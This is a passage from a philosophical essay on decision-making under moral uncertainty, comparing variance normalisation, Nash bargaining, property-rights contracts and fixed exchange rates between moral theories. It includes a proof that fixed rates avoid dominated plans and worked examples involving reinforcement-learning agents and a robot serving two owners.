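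Cotton-Barratt and Greaves point out that this can be remedied by rescaling using only the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one theory without a loss on another. The rat study is not on the frontier, so it would no longer affect the scores. But the remedy does not help the agent with two menus, because all three options on each of her menus are on the frontier.

### Rescaling over every possible option

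The agent would avoid the loss on the two menus if she used the same scale for both. She could get such a scale by normalising over every option that anyone could ever face, instead of only those in a particular decision. In the constructed example, the two theories are mirror images. If the full set of possible options is also symmetrical, a unit on T1 counts the same as a unit on T2. T1's favourite then has the highest sum on menu one, T2's favourite has the highest sum on menu two, and she gets (10, 10).

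MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should equalise the theories' variance over this larger set. They think theories whose values cannot be compared should have "equal say", so that a theory's influence over a wide range of decisions depends only on the agent's credence in it. They measure a theory's say by how far its values are from those of a theory that ranks all options equally. If we treat the values of *n* options as coordinates, that distance is the standard deviation times the square root of *n*, so theories with the same variance have the same say.

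In their example against equalising the range, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. The lower limit is the value of forcing ten billion people to live in agony. On the absolutist theory, acts are either permissible or wrong, with little in between. If both theories have the same range, telling a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as all that agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie is then not permitted to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism falls to 0.000001 per cent.

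Equalising the theories' variance instead of their range reduces the absolutist theory's influence. Suppose half of all options are at the top of the absolutist scale and half at the bottom, so its standard deviation is half its range. Suppose also that 98 per cent of options are in the middle of the utilitarian scale, with 1 per cent at each end, so its standard deviation is only about 7 per cent of its range. A given difference on the utilitarian theory then counts about seven times as much, relative to the absolutist one, as it would if we equalised range.

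Total utilitarianism in its usual form has no upper or lower limit, since adding more happy people always makes the world better. Its range over all possible options is infinite, and rescaling an infinite range to run from 0 to 1 would erase the finite differences within it. MacAskill and colleagues count it as an advantage of their variance method that it works for many unbounded theories. But to calculate a variance over infinitely many options, we need a measure, which specifies how much weight each option gets.

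If we give weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... to options that save 1, 2, 3, ... lives, the variance is 2. If we give the same weights to options that save 2, 4, 8, ... lives, each option adds one life to the average, so the average is infinite and the variance is undefined. Even when the variance is finite, it depends on the weights. Someone who gives more weight to options that affect enormous populations will get a larger variance for total utilitarianism, and so a lower value for each life saved relative to other theories. The theories themselves don't seem to determine which weights are correct.

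Normalising over all possible options therefore fixes the problem with separate menus by making the exchange rate constant, but choosing the measure brings back much of the arbitrariness of choosing an exchange rate. The choice between serious options can also still depend on whether the set of all possible options includes ones that are worse on every theory, and Cotton-Barratt and Greaves observe that it would be better if it did not.

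### Bargaining between theories

A bargaining rule uses the sizes of the differences within each theory and needs no exchange rate. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves adapt a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for negotiations between people. Each theory has an imaginary representative, and the disagreement point says how well each theory would do if they failed to agree. With two theories, the rule is to choose the option, or the lottery over options, that maximises

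(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's values on the two theories, d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point, and p₁ and p₂ are the agent's credences. The solution must also be at least as good as the disagreement point on both theories. The credences appear as exponents, which is why the solution is called asymmetric; in Nash's original version all parties count equally.

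Multiplying every value on T1 by a thousand multiplies the whole expression by the same constant for every option, so the choice stays the same. The choice also stays the same if we split a theory into two identical copies and divide its credence between them. This isn't true of My Favourite Theory, because a theory that has been split may no longer have the highest credence.

In the simplest case there are two options, T1 favours one and T2 the other, and the disagreement point gives each theory its worst available value. We can then set each theory's best value at 1 and its worst at 0. A lottery that gives T1's favourite with probability λ has an expected value of λ on T1 and 1 − λ on T2. The product λ^p₁ × (1 − λ)^p₂ is largest when λ equals p₁, the agent's credence in T1. The agent should therefore hold a lottery that gives each theory's favourite with probability equal to her credence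 in that theory. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves call this the random dictator.

With more options, the rule tends to favour compromises. In one of their examples, two options have values of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third has (0.7, 0.7). If her credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent takes the third option with certainty.

The disagreement point is harder to interpret. It represents what happens if the parties fail to agree, but theories do not negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves consider the worst available value on each theory, the random dictator's lottery, and some outside standard such as doing nothing. The choice of disagreement point can determine the outcome. Suppose two options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) on theories T1 and T2, and the agent is 99 per cent confident in T1. If the disagreement point is (0,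 0), the option T1 ranks higher is chosen with 99 per cent probability. If it is (−100, 0), the option T2 ranks higher is chosen for certain, because failure to agree would be so bad on T1 that its representative has almost no bargaining power.

### One bargain or several

In the example with two menus, (0, 0) is the worst value on each menu. If the agent bargains over menu one alone, the solution is a lottery with a 1/6 chance of T1's best option and a 5/6 chance of the compromise. Its expected value is 5 on T1 and about 1.17 on T2. Menu two reverses these figures, so two separate bargains give her about (6.17, 6.17). That is better than the (5.4, 5.4) from range normalisation, but a single bargain over all nine combinations of choices gives her (10, 10).

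Cotton-Barratt and Greaves call this the problem of small worlds and illustrate it with Jenny, who faces two independent choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has a credence of 1/2 in total utilitarianism, on which the choice of donation matters far more, and 1/2 in a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters far more. The table gives the value of each combination of options, with the value under total utilitarianism listed first.

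| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains over all four combinations, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. If she treats the choices separately, the theories disagree about the two options in each, so she flips a coin for each choice. All four combinations are then equally likely, and their average value is 0 on both theories, compared with the 9 she could have had. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves object that how finely she should divide her decisions seems arbitrary. These averages support the more specific objection that dividing them this way leads her to follow a dominated plan.

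Cotton-Barratt and Greaves think that maximising expected value across theories has no direct counterpart to this problem, provided that the theories agree that the issues are separable. That is true if the exchange rate between the theories stays the same, but not if Jenny rescales them at each choice. If she considered her choices one at a time, range normalisation would make the options in each choice tie. It would therefore permit her to kill the one person and support homeless people, with a result of (−9, −9).

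Bargaining also fails to rescue the agent in Case Two if she waits until she has read the paper. The theories disagree at both nodes, so with the worst values as the disagreement point, she should go up with a probability equal to her credence in the theory that the paper supports, 1/2 + ε. Conditional on either theory, this plan has an expected value of

3.5 + ε + 4ε².

When ε is 0.1, that comes to 3.64, compared with 3.4 under My Favourite Theory. Bargaining therefore reduces her loss, but she would still do better by always going down, which gives her 4 on both theories. The bargaining figure stays below 4 whenever ε is less than 1/4, the same limit as before. If she bargained over whole plans before reading the paper, she would choose always to go down.

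The lotteries create a separate difficulty over time. Suppose Jenny flips the coin and it comes up in favour of killing. Both options are still available, and her credences and the disagreement point are unchanged, so if she applies the rule again, it recommends another flip. She can act on the result only if she treats it as binding, which means doing something now because of a lottery that is already over.

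Cotton-Barratt and Greaves have a different worry about lotteries. Many people who are torn between helping the poor and helping animals want to divide their donations. When the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money it gets, the bargaining rule supports dividing the money, but it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause just as highly. Few of these people would be just as happy with the coin. In a 2019 draft, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value, but in the published version they say it is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

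### Property rights and contracts across time

A bargain can cover several choices without treating them as a single choice, if the representatives can make promises about what they will do later. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in the theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like, or trade and make contracts with each other. The agent should then do what the representatives would collectively do. A donor with a credence of 60 per cent in a theory that favours global health, and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations, should divide her money 60 to 40 between the two causes if neither representative would gain from a trade.

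Lloyd's case "Priorities" shows how contracts connect one choice to the next. The agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories and gets 100 units of money now and another 100 later. She can spend the first 100 on goods D or E, and the second 100 on E or F. A unit of D is worth 10 on T1 and 1 on T2, a unit of F is worth 1 on T1 and 10 on T2, and a unit of E is worth 2 on both. Without a contract, each theory's representative spends 50 units of money per period on whichever good its theory values more. The agent ends up with 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, worth 750 on each theory. If T2's representative agrees to buy D now in return for T1's representative buying F later, she gets 100 units of D and 100 of F, worth 1,100 on each theory.

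Lloyd uses a rule he calls Position Maximin to decide which contract the representatives will make. He considers only the agreements that leave no one worse off than having no deal and that no alternative would improve on for everyone. For each representative, he scores each agreement by the fraction of these agreements that are no better for that representative. He then picks the agreement whose lowest score is highest. He doesn't use Nash's solution because it requires every theory to evaluate risky options by their expected value. He regards Position Maximin as a promising candidate rather than the only one.

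Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, keep the proportional shares but return to Nash's solution. They use the symmetric version of his formula because credences already determine the shares. Their disagreement point is what would happen if each representative used its own share without a contract. This point has a clearer basis than a worst value chosen for convenience, because each theory starts with what the agent's credence in it entitles it to.

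When a choice cannot be divided up like money, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that representative's theory. The winner decides, subject to any contracts the representatives made beforehand. The donor with the three clinics does well under this rule. In January the lottery over infertility treatment and family planning is worth 0.8 on total utilitarianism and −0.8 on average utilitarianism. Pain relief is worth 3 on both, so the representatives agree to it. They would still agree to it in December, whichever theory the argument had supported.

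Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agent should hold the lottery when no contract settles the matter. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless the agent pushes a man into its path, and she is 90 per cent confident that pushing him is wrong. One of the three philosophers finds a 10 per cent chance of pushing him plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version, in which the agent does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select.

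That version removes the coin tosses, but in Case Two the agent probably does slightly worse than she would by holding the lottery. The representatives have nothing to gain from a contract at either node, so she most likely follows the theory she now favours and goes up at both nodes, exactly as under My Favourite Theory.

On the two menus, the result depends on whether a contract can cover both. Suppose the representatives can agree only on definite options. If they consider each menu separately, T1's representative refuses the compromise on menu one, because it is worth only 4 on T1 and the lottery has an expected value of 5. A lottery on each menu gives the agent an expected total of (6, 6). If she avoids lotteries, the two favourites on each menu are tied, so she may take (0, 2) and then (2, 0). A contract that covers both menus gives T1's representative control of menu one and T2's representative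 control of menu two, for a total of (10, 10).

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply to the problem of small worlds with a view they call decisionism, on which an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Nobody can decide today on a plan for every situation she will ever face, but Jenny can easily decide on any of her four combinations. She should therefore bargain over all four, and as a result she will let the two die and reduce extinction risk.

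This seems a good answer to Jenny's case and to the two menus. It becomes less helpful as the number of choices grows, since twenty menus with three options each allow almost 3.5 billion combinations. An agent who can't consider them all will have to divide them into groups, and how she groups them may affect what she ends up with. But an agent who doesn't know that a second menu is coming can't be blamed for failing to plan for it.

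### When credences change after the bargain

Lloyd thinks that an agent who has changed her mind should not be held to an earlier contract about future choices by "the dead hand of her past credences". He proposes that, at each new choice, she work out what the representatives would have agreed about all the choices she has faced so far if she had always had her present credences and evidence. She then carries out the part of that imaginary agreement that concerns the present choice.

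Moderate changes of mind need not undo a contract. Suppose the agent takes T1's favourite from menu one under a contract, and then becomes more confident in T1. With a credence of *q* in T1, its representative could expect 12*q* from the two lotteries, compared with 10 from the contract. If *q* is at most 5/6, the representative would still have accepted the contract, and the agent should still take T2's favourite from menu two.

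New evidence about the facts can also change the terms, as Lloyd's case "Risk" shows. The agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories. She has 100 units to spend now on G or H, and a 20 per cent chance of getting another 100 to spend later on I or J.

| Value of one unit | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 2 |
| I | 1 | −6 |
| J | −16 | 1 |

T1's representative stands to lose most in the second round, when T2's representative would spend its share on J. The two representatives make what amounts to an insurance contract. The agent spends everything on H now, as T2's representative would like, and if the extra money comes, she will spend 75.21 units of it on I and the rest on J. The expected value of this contract is 35.71 on T1 and 114.71 on T2, compared with 0 and 100 without it.

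If the money does come, Lloyd thinks the agent should do what the representatives would have agreed to had they known it would, which is to spend only 55.04 units on I. He argues that T1 should not benefit from the agent's earlier lack of complete evidence.

At the start, the policy of spending everything on H, and then 55.04 units on I if the money comes, has an expected value of about −32.9 on T1 and 142.9 on T2. The plan is better on T2 than the original contract, so it is not dominated, but on T1 it is worse than having made no contract. T1's representative gave up its share of the first round in return for insurance, which was reduced as soon as it was needed. A representative who foresaw this would not have signed. Lloyd rules out such foresight by stipulating that the representatives believe their contracts about future choices will be strictly enforced, although his rule allows the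 agent to revise them.

In Case Two, the same policy leads to a dominated plan. Before she reads the paper, the representatives would agree that she should go down, whichever theory the paper supports. Once she has read it, the representative of the supported theory has a larger share and knows which node she is at. The representatives would now reach a different agreement, which returns her to the lottery or to going up every time. An agent who always recalculates from her present credences can therefore do worse according to both theories, but to honour the earlier agreement she must act on credences she no longer has.

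### Artificial agents with several fixed theories

Designers can give artificial agents several moral theories and fixed credences in them, which removes the problem of changing one's mind but leaves the others. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained such agents by trial and error in small simulated versions of the trolley problem, using two ways of combining theories at each step. In "Nash voting", a separate learner for each theory decides how strongly to vote for each action, and votes have a cost. "Variance voting" applies variance normalisation to each theory's estimated values.

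These agents face a version of the problem of foresight. Q-learning, a common training method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow it. If the agent makes a separate estimate for each theory, each estimate assumes that later actions will be the best according to that theory alone, when in fact the theories will share control. Researchers call this the illusion of control. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided it by using estimates based on the actions the agent actually takes.

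A constructed example shows how the illusion can lead to a loss. A household robot has equal credence in two theories, one about welfare and one about privacy, and the values below are already on a common scale. The robot can fetch a spare key, which is worth −1 on the welfare theory and −0.1 on the privacy theory. With the key, it can enter a locked room to check on a resident, which is worth 5 on the welfare theory and −10 on the privacy theory. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both.

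On the welfare theory, fetching the key seems to be worth 4, because the estimate assumes that the robot will go in. On the privacy theory it seems to be worth −0.1, because the estimate assumes that the robot won't. The average is 1.95, so the robot fetches the key. At the door, going in has an average value of −2.5, so the robot stays outside. It has lost 1 on the welfare theory and 0.1 on the privacy theory, and gained nothing on either. If both estimates had used the robot's actual later behaviour, fetching the key would have had a negative value on each theory, and the robot would not have fetched it. Evaluating options in this way is called sophisticated choice. It is enough to prevent the loss here because the exchange rate is fixed.

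More recent work has the agent compare longer courses of action. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Simon Kolker and colleagues (2025) developed an algorithm that searches over policies and evaluates their possible outcomes under several moral theories. It chooses among policies by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asks whether it was defensible. They applied the algorithm to a case about whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Comparing whole policies allows an agent to notice that taking T1's favourite from menu one and T2's favourite from menu two is better than compromising twice. But the number of policies grows rapidly with the number of steps, so a planner with limited computing power faces much the same difficulty as a person trying to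 plan her whole life.

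## Fixed exchange rates between theories

The household robot stops losing value once it predicts its own behaviour correctly, because its two theories share a fixed scale. More generally, an agent cannot follow a dominated plan if it updates its credences by Bayes' rule, foresees its later choices, and always maximises the sum across theories of credence × exchange rate × value, with fixed, positive exchange rates. Gustafsson states this result without proof, but the proof takes only two steps.

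### The proof

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of pᵢ in each theory Tᵢ and gives a unit of value on that theory the exchange rate rᵢ. Let Vᵢ(π) be the expected value of plan π on Tᵢ, supposing that Tᵢ is true. The plan's overall score is

S(π) = p₁r₁V₁(π) + p₂r₂V₂(π) + …

A plan with the highest score cannot be dominated. If another plan had a higher expected value on every theory, every term in its sum would be larger, and its score would be higher. The same reasoning rules out a plan that does worse than another on at least one theory and no better on any, so the agent also satisfies the stronger version of the plan-dominance principle.

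The second step is to show that an agent who decides one node at a time ends up with a highest-scoring plan. Suppose it receives one of several pieces of evidence and then makes a choice. By Bayes' rule, evidence e changes its credence in Tᵢ to

pᵢ(e) = pᵢ × P(e | Tᵢ) ÷ P(e).

Let Vᵢ(π | e) be the plan's expected value on Tᵢ once e has arrived. The agent now chooses whatever maximises

S(π | e) = p₁(e)r₁V₁(π | e) + p₂(e)r₂V₂(π | e) + …

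According to the law of total expectation, an overall average equals the average of the averages within each case, weighted by how probable each case is. Vᵢ(π) is therefore the sum of P(e | Tᵢ) × Vᵢ(π | e) over all the pieces of evidence. If we substitute this into the first formula, each term contains pᵢ × P(e | Tᵢ), which by Bayes' rule equals P(e) × pᵢ(e). Collecting the terms for each piece of evidence gives

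S(π) = P(e₁)S(π | e₁) + P(e₂)S(π | e₂) + …

The plan's score at the start is thus an average of its scores at the later nodes. The agent's choice after e₁ affects only the first term of this average, and its choice after e₂ affects only the second, so the best choice at each node is also part of the best plan from the start.

In a longer tree, we apply the same argument to the last choices first and work backwards. An earlier choice may affect which evidence arrives, as when the agent decides whether to read a paper, but each earlier option's score is still an average of the scores that follow it. Choosing between tied options does not change the plan's score.

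Besides constant exchange rates, the proof assumes that the agent correctly predicts its later choices, that each theory ranks risky options by their expected value, and that nothing the agent does changes which theory is correct.

### Case Two at different rates

In Case Two, the agent reads a paper that raises her credence in one of two theories from 0.5 to 0.6, and then chooses to go up or down. Going up gains one unit on the theory the paper supports and loses three on the other. The table gives the scores of both options at each node, first with equal exchange rates, then with T1 counting three times as heavily as T2, and finally with whichever theory has the higher credence counting three times as heavily as the other.

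| Rate (T1 : T2) | Node *a*: up / down | Node *b*: up / down | Plan | Value on T1 and T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 3.4 / 4 | 3.4 / 4 | Down at both | (4, 4) |
| 3 : 1 | 9.4 / 8.8 | 4.2 / 7.2 | Up at *a*, down at *b* | (4.6, 2.8) |
| 3 : 1 at *a*, 1 : 3 at *b* | 9.4 / 8.8 | 9.4 / 8.8 | Up at both | (3.4, 3.4) |

The second agent does much worse on T2 than the first but better on T1, so neither plan dominates the other. The third agent follows the dominated plan even though she maximises expected value at both nodes. She would have avoided that plan if she had used either of her two exchange rates throughout.

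Let *r* be the value of a unit on T1 relative to a unit on T2. At node *a* she goes up if 0.6 × *r* × 1 is greater than 0.4 × 3, so *r* must be above 2. At node *b* she goes up if 0.6 × 1 is greater than 0.4 × *r* × 3, so *r* must be below 1/2. No value of *r* satisfies both conditions, so with these numbers no fixed rate makes her go up at both nodes. For any ε, the two thresholds are k and 1/k, where k = 3(1/2 − ε) ÷ (1/2 + ε). A fixed rate can make her go up at both nodes only when k is below 1, which happens when ε is above 1/4, the limit at which Up-Up stops being dominated.

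The third agent counts the news twice. She is right to raise her credence in the theory the paper supports, but she then also treats that theory's units as worth more. It would be easy to do this without noticing, because a theory that comes to seem more plausible may also come to seem more important. Applying range normalisation one node at a time has the same effect, since it sets the rate at 3 to 1 at node *a* and 1 to 3 at node *b*.

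### The converse

Constant rates are enough to avoid dominated plans. They are also very nearly necessary because, if the agent can randomise between plans, every undominated plan maximises some fixed weighted sum of the theories' values.

To see why, we can plot each plan as a point, with its expected values on T1 and T2 as the horizontal and vertical coordinates. An agent who can randomise between two plans can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the points she can reach form a convex region. An undominated plan lies on the upper right edge of this region, so we can draw a straight line through it with the whole region on or below the line. The slope of that line gives weights for T1 and T2 under which no available plan has a higher weighted sum than the undominated plan.

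Randomisation is essential to this argument. Suppose three options have values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) under two theories. None of them dominates another. But for any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the first two options scores 0.5 or more, while the third scores 0.4. If the agent can toss a fair coin between the first two, she gets an expected value of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the third. An agent who refuses to toss coins could choose the third option without following a dominated plan, even though no exchange rate would recommend it.

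Some of the weights may also be zero, which means ignoring those theories. My Favourite Theory gives T2 zero weight when T1 has the higher credence, but it moves all the weight to T2 if new evidence raises T2's credence above T1's.

The converse also specifies how the weights must change. If Tᵢ starts with weight wᵢ, then after evidence e the plan must maximise a sum in which that weight is multiplied by P(e | Tᵢ), the probability of e given Tᵢ. Suppose the starting weights are 3 for T1 and 1 for T2. If the paper supports T1, they become 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. If it supports T2, they become 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, a ratio of 2 to 1. Going up requires a ratio above 3 to 1, in favour of T1 at node *a* and in favour of T2 at node *b*, so she goes up at *a* and down at *b*.

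Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's credences by the same factors and then divides them all by the same number, so constant exchange rates automatically give her the required weights. Conversely, if she has credence pᵢ in each theory i and follows an undominated plan, her choices fit the exchange rates rᵢ = wᵢ ÷ pᵢ. Someone who thinks comparisons between theories are meaningless but avoids dominated plans therefore still behaves as if she were making them.

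This result doesn't show that the theories really are comparable. It also doesn't show that only one rate fits her behaviour, since every rate between 1/2 and 2 leads her to go down twice in Case Two. Different decision trees may also require different weights, so an agent who bargains over whole plans, one tree at a time, can follow an undominated plan in each tree without having one set of rates for all of them. Gustafsson suggests that the stronger dominance principle may be as close as we can get to maximising expected value without comparing theories.

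### A machine with two owners

The converse comes from research on machines that act for more than one person. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people with different values and beliefs who build a machine together. It derives a condition that the machine's policy must satisfy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both people when each judges by their own beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops the result and illustrates it with a robot that divides a cake.

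Alice and Bob own the robot. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. They disagree about what the robot's camera will show. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of appearing with a red tint and a 10 per cent chance of appearing green, and Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second policy.

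A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after looking at the cake would not follow that policy. With equal weights, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, whatever the tint. Splitting remains best unless one person's weight exceeds 2/3, in which case the robot always gives that person the whole cake. To follow the policy that both owners prefer, the robot must shift its weights. If the weights start equal and the robot sees red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it still scores 20.

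Desai and colleagues prove the general result by imagining a world where a weighted coin, tossed at the start, determines which of the machine's two owners has true beliefs and a utility function that counts. The machine never sees how the coin landed. A policy's expected payoff in this world is the weighted sum of its expected utilities for the two owners, so the Pareto optimal policies are those that are best for a single agent who is uncertain about the coin. As observations arrive, this agent becomes more confident that the coin selected whichever owner predicted them better. Desai and colleagues describe this as a belief about which utility function is "correct". A machine that compromises between two owners therefore acts like a single agent who is uncertain between two theories of value.

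For Alice and Bob, the shift settles a bet. If the camera shows green, Alice loses the cake because she predicted badly, but her liking for cake is as legitimate as before. Alice and Bob's agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense. For the morally uncertain agent, however, news that shifts weight towards T1 is evidence that T1 is correct.

### From people to theories

If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights would never change. Desai and colleagues point out that this special case gives the formula in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. When everyone agrees on the probabilities, a policy that cannot be improved for everyone maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

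Stefan Riedener adapted Harsanyi's argument to moral uncertainty by replacing the people with theories. In Gustafsson's explanation of the argument, the agent judges how good her options are overall, given her uncertainty. Suppose these judgements satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that two options are equally good overall whenever they are equally good on every theory, and that one is better overall whenever it is at least as good on every theory and better on some. Her judgements then have a unique representation as an expected utility, which gives the exchange rates between the theories.

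Gustafsson objects that many different sets of judgements satisfy these conditions. In Case Two, one agent may judge that going down twice is best overall and another that going up at *a* and down at *b* is best. Both agents' judgements can satisfy every condition, and the theorem doesn't determine which agent to imitate. He also mentions William MacAskill's objection that a morally uncertain person wants to know which overall judgements to make, whereas this method requires her to supply them.

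The theorem explains why the rates have to be constant, and a problem in the ethics of distribution shows what happens when they vary. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. They therefore transform each person's well-being with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, and add up the results. Ex-post prioritarians do this for each possible outcome and then take the expected total. Ex-ante prioritarians first calculate each person's expected well-being, then transform it and add up the results.

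Suppose one person can have either a well-being of 9 for certain or an even chance of 15 or 4. The gamble has an expected value of 9.5, but its average square root is about 2.94, compared with 3 for the certain option. An ex-post prioritarian who ranks options by average square root would choose the certain option, even though it is worse in expectation for the only person affected. Ex-ante prioritarians avoid this result and count that as an advantage. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that ex-ante prioritarians face the same problem when a choice follows a chance event.

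A version with the same numbers has two people and a fair coin. After the toss, the agent can give both people 9, or give 15 to one and 4 to the other. The first person would get the 15 on heads, and the second on tails. Once the coin has landed, the equal division scores 3 + 3 = 6 and the unequal one about 3.87 + 2 = 5.87, so an ex-ante prioritarian divides equally either way. Before the toss, each person therefore has an expected well-being of 9, but it would be 9.5 if the agent were to choose the unequal division however the coin landed.

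Before the toss, the two people have the same expectations, so the agent gives their well-being equal weight. After heads, a unit of well-being for the person who might drop to 4 counts for more than a unit for the person who might rise to 15, and after tails the weights are reversed. A resolute prioritarian could settle on the unequal division in advance. But Gustafsson notes that she would then have to knowingly benefit the better-off person when she could have given the worse-off person almost as much.

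Nash bargaining has the same structure, because maximising the product in its formula is equivalent to maximising the product's logarithm,

p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂),

and the logarithm, like the square root, rises more and more slowly. An agent who bargains afresh at each node is in effect an ex-ante prioritarian about theories, which explains why bargaining after reading the paper in Case Two leads to a dominated plan. Prioritarians at least have a reason for letting the weights vary, since a person who is badly off may have a stronger claim to help. It is hard to find a similar reason in the case of theories, because nobody is worse off merely because an option ranks low on a theory.

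### Arbitrary rates and amplified copies

The drawback of fixed rates is that the agent has to choose them, which brings back the exchange-rate problem. In some cases the exact rate hardly matters. The agent in Case Two goes down twice at any exchange rate between 1/2 and 2, so she only needs a rough idea of how the theories compare. With total and average utilitarianism, however, the candidate rates differ by a factor of billions, and most choices on which the two theories disagree will depend on the rate she picks.

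One proposal is that moral value has a universal scale. All moral theories would then describe the same quantity in the same units, like rival estimates of a mountain's height in metres, and comparing them would need no separate exchange rate. Gustafsson doubts that such a scale exists, but argues that it wouldn't help even if it did. On a universal scale, two versions of utilitarianism could rank every option and every gamble identically, but with all the differences in value larger on the second, which he calls an amplified variant of the first. The agent must then divide her credence between them, but the standard arguments for utilitarianism support both equally.

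How she divides her credence in T1 between copies of the theory can determine what she does. Suppose that T1 in Case Two comes in two copies, one on the same scale as T2 and the other ten times as large. If a share *s* of her credence in T1 goes to the larger copy, a unit on T1 counts on average for 1 + 9*s* units on T2. She goes up at node *a* once that figure exceeds 2, so moving slightly more than a ninth of her credence in T1 to the larger copy changes her plan. No argument for T1 gives her a reason to choose one share over another, so the universal scale has replaced an arbitrary exchange rate with an arbitrary distribution of credence.

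Amplified copies also make the dominance principle easier to satisfy. Suppose the paper would support T1 with a probability of 0.95 if the large copy of T1 were true, and that the same holds for T2. In the units of either large copy, divided by ten, Up-Up is worth 4.8 and Down-Down is worth 4. An agent who goes up twice can then claim that she was learning which copy was true, and that her plan was not worse on every theory. The principle constrains her only if she isn't allowed to invent copies for this purpose. She would have no evidence for these copies, since nothing in the arguments for T1 bears on its size.

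### Desires, hypotheses and attitudes to risk

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, looks for a common scale in the agent's own desires. He describes a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which a gift to an effective malaria charity is worth 1,000 and a gift to her family is worth 10, and a credence of 0.6 in another on which the charity is worth 40 and her family 60. The expected value is 424 for the charity and 40 for her family, but rescaling one of the theories can reverse this ranking, as with the donor's gifts.

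Makins thinks the mistake is to take the numbers from the theories. The lottery winner should instead ask how much she would want to make each gift supposing the first theory were true, and then supposing the second were. Her answers all measure the strength of her own desires, so they are on one scale. The method also works for views that assign no values at all, such as the Ten Commandments. A theory with enormous stakes need not determine all her choices when she thinks it very unlikely, because even supposing it is true, she may not care about those stakes in proportion to their size.

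Richard Bradley argues that we cannot compare desires across different suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that we compare beliefs across suppositions without difficulty. For example, we can ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test. He admits that the corresponding questions about desires may be hard to answer.

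If the lottery winner's desires stay the same, the proof applies to them, and she will never follow a plan that she would want less than another on every supposition. But she may still follow a plan that is dominated according to the theories themselves. For example, if her desire for an option rises with the square root of its value on whichever theory she supposes true, she would choose an option worth 4 on both theories over an even chance of 8 or 1, which has an expected value of 4.5 on both. Makins could accept this, since he holds that instrumental rationality doesn't require any particular degree of moral commitment. He is therefore answering a different question from that of someone who wants to do as well as she can by the theories.

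Her desires might also change with her credences. Someone who becomes more devoted to a theory as it becomes more plausible has an exchange rate that favours whichever theory she has more credence in, and in Case Two that leads to the dominated plan. Makins's account of rationality doesn't seem to rule this out.

Jennifer Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) proposes a way to maximise expected value without comparing theories, by dividing the agent's credence among normative hypotheses more limited than theories. Ron Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, replies that comparisons of value need justification even when they aren't between theories, so Carr's method still faces the problem, though he thinks there is a way to apply it.

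The difficulty can return when the exchange rate itself is uncertain. Suppose the donor with the three clinics stops asking which theory is true and asks only how the value of one birth compares with the value of relieving one patient's pain. She thinks it equally likely that the birth is four times as valuable and that it is a quarter as valuable. If she measures value in units of pain relief, a birth is worth (4 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 2.125 on average, so births seem better. If she measures it in births, relieving one patient's pain is worth 2.125 on average, so pain relief seems better. She has to decide which of the two has the same value under both hypotheses, and her credences do not determine this comparison between hypotheses.

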